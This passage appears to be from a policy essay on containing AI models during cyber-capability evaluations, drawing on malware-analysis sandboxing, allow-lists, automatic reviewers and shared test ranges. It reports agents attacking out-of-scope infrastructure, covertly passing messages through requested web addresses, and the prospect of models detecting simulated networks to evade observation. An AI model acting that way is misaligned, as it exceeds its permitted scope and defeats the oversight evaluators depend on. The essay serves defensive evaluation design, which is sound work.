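The problem AI evaluators face is more like that of malware analysts than that of microbiologists. Malware analysts run hostile programs to study them, and some of those programs check for signs of a laboratory and stay inactive if they find any. Analysts commonly run a sample in a virtual machine on an isolated network, then restore the machine from a clean copy. Much malware does little without an internet connection, so they also simulate the internet with software that answers requests for web addresses, supplies made-up pages and accepts email without delivering it.

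AI evaluators could build a larger version, with a copied package registry, saved web pages and a local code-sharing site whose maintainers are simulated. If Mythos 5 had attacked a project there, the institute could have watched the whole attempt without exposing a real developer to it.

A program can sometimes detect that the network around it is simulated. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware tried to contact an unregistered web address before attacking a computer, and shut down if it got an answer. A researcher largely halted the outbreak by registering the address. He suspected that WannaCry's makers had added the check to detect laboratories, where simulators often answer every request. A capable model could run the same check, so a good simulator must also return realistic errors.

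When a test needs something from the live internet, evaluators can use an allow-list that permits only particular actions, such as downloading a specified file. UK AISI is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges to keep them realistic. A rule that permits downloads from a whole website would be too loose, because a model can put a message in the address it requests. OpenAI found agents exchanging information in much this way during training. Permitting only exact addresses makes this much harder.

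Unlike biology, malware analysis offers practical tools for imitating the outside world and experience with programs that try to detect observation. But it has no equivalent of the select agent programme's registration, inspections and compulsory incident reports, so evaluators would still need to look to biosafety for those. Most malware samples are also finished programs, whereas a model can invent a new approach halfway through a run.

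### Could safer behaviour replace containment?

The instructions and harness from OpenAI's released products cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Better instructions cost much less than isolated hardware, so the result looks like a strong argument for relaxing containment.

The result is preliminary. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to the set-up for ChatGPT in one passage and to the set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Both passages say only that the tendency "can" fall this far, so the typical reduction may be smaller.

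A hundredfold reduction would also leave considerable risk in a large evaluation. If a model's rate of out-of-scope runs fell from 21% to 0.21%, the chance of at least one such run would still be 19% in 100 independent runs and 88% in 1,000. Good behaviour by most agents may not be enough either. Some of the agents that found OpenAI's message board called the attack unethical and refused to join, but the others carried on.

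Using the product set-up would also partly defeat the purpose of tests with reduced safeguards, since a thief who steals the weights will run them without OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI found that the systems it uses to block dangerous hacking would have flagged the models' answers to ExploitGym itself. Leaving those systems on might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have kept OpenAI from measuring the models' hacking ability.

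Evaluators may still be able to keep some protections. Codex's instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, but they need not stop it from attacking its assigned target. Evaluators could run a sample of tasks with and without such instructions, and keep the instructions if the scores are similar. OpenAI also has an automatic reviewer that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. A reviewer designed for evaluations could block attacks on the package service while allowing attacks on the test target. Because it would miss some actions, it should supplement a closed sandbox, not replace it.

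### The burden on small evaluators

Many containment measures take the same time or money whether an evaluator plans a few runs or thousands. If a test requires 40 hours of log review, that is about 14 seconds per run for a company with 10,000 runs and 12 minutes per run for a university group with 200. Dedicated hardware and live monitoring add to the difference. Strict tiers could therefore drive out small groups and leave developers with fewer independent critics.

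Exempting small evaluators would be a mistake, since the UK institute's incident took only 122 runs. Risk-based tiers already give them some relief, because a group testing a weak model with its safeguards on and no outbound access would stay in the lowest tier. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, lists small and medium businesses among its intended readers, and several of its main recommendations, such as short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdowns, mostly require staff time.

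Small groups could share a facility for the higher tiers. Many hospitals send dangerous samples to a specialist laboratory instead of building their own high-containment rooms. A public institute or a group of universities could likewise run a closed cyber range and let outsiders bring their own tasks. Developers could offer this service too, but they would see the tasks in advance and control the logs, which would make the results less independent.

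Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the UK institute's evaluation tools. Sharing tools risks common-cause failure, because one wrong setting can expose everyone's tests. A shared range would therefore need unusually thorough audits, but its users could split the cost. A small group probably could not afford an equally good audit of its own sandbox.
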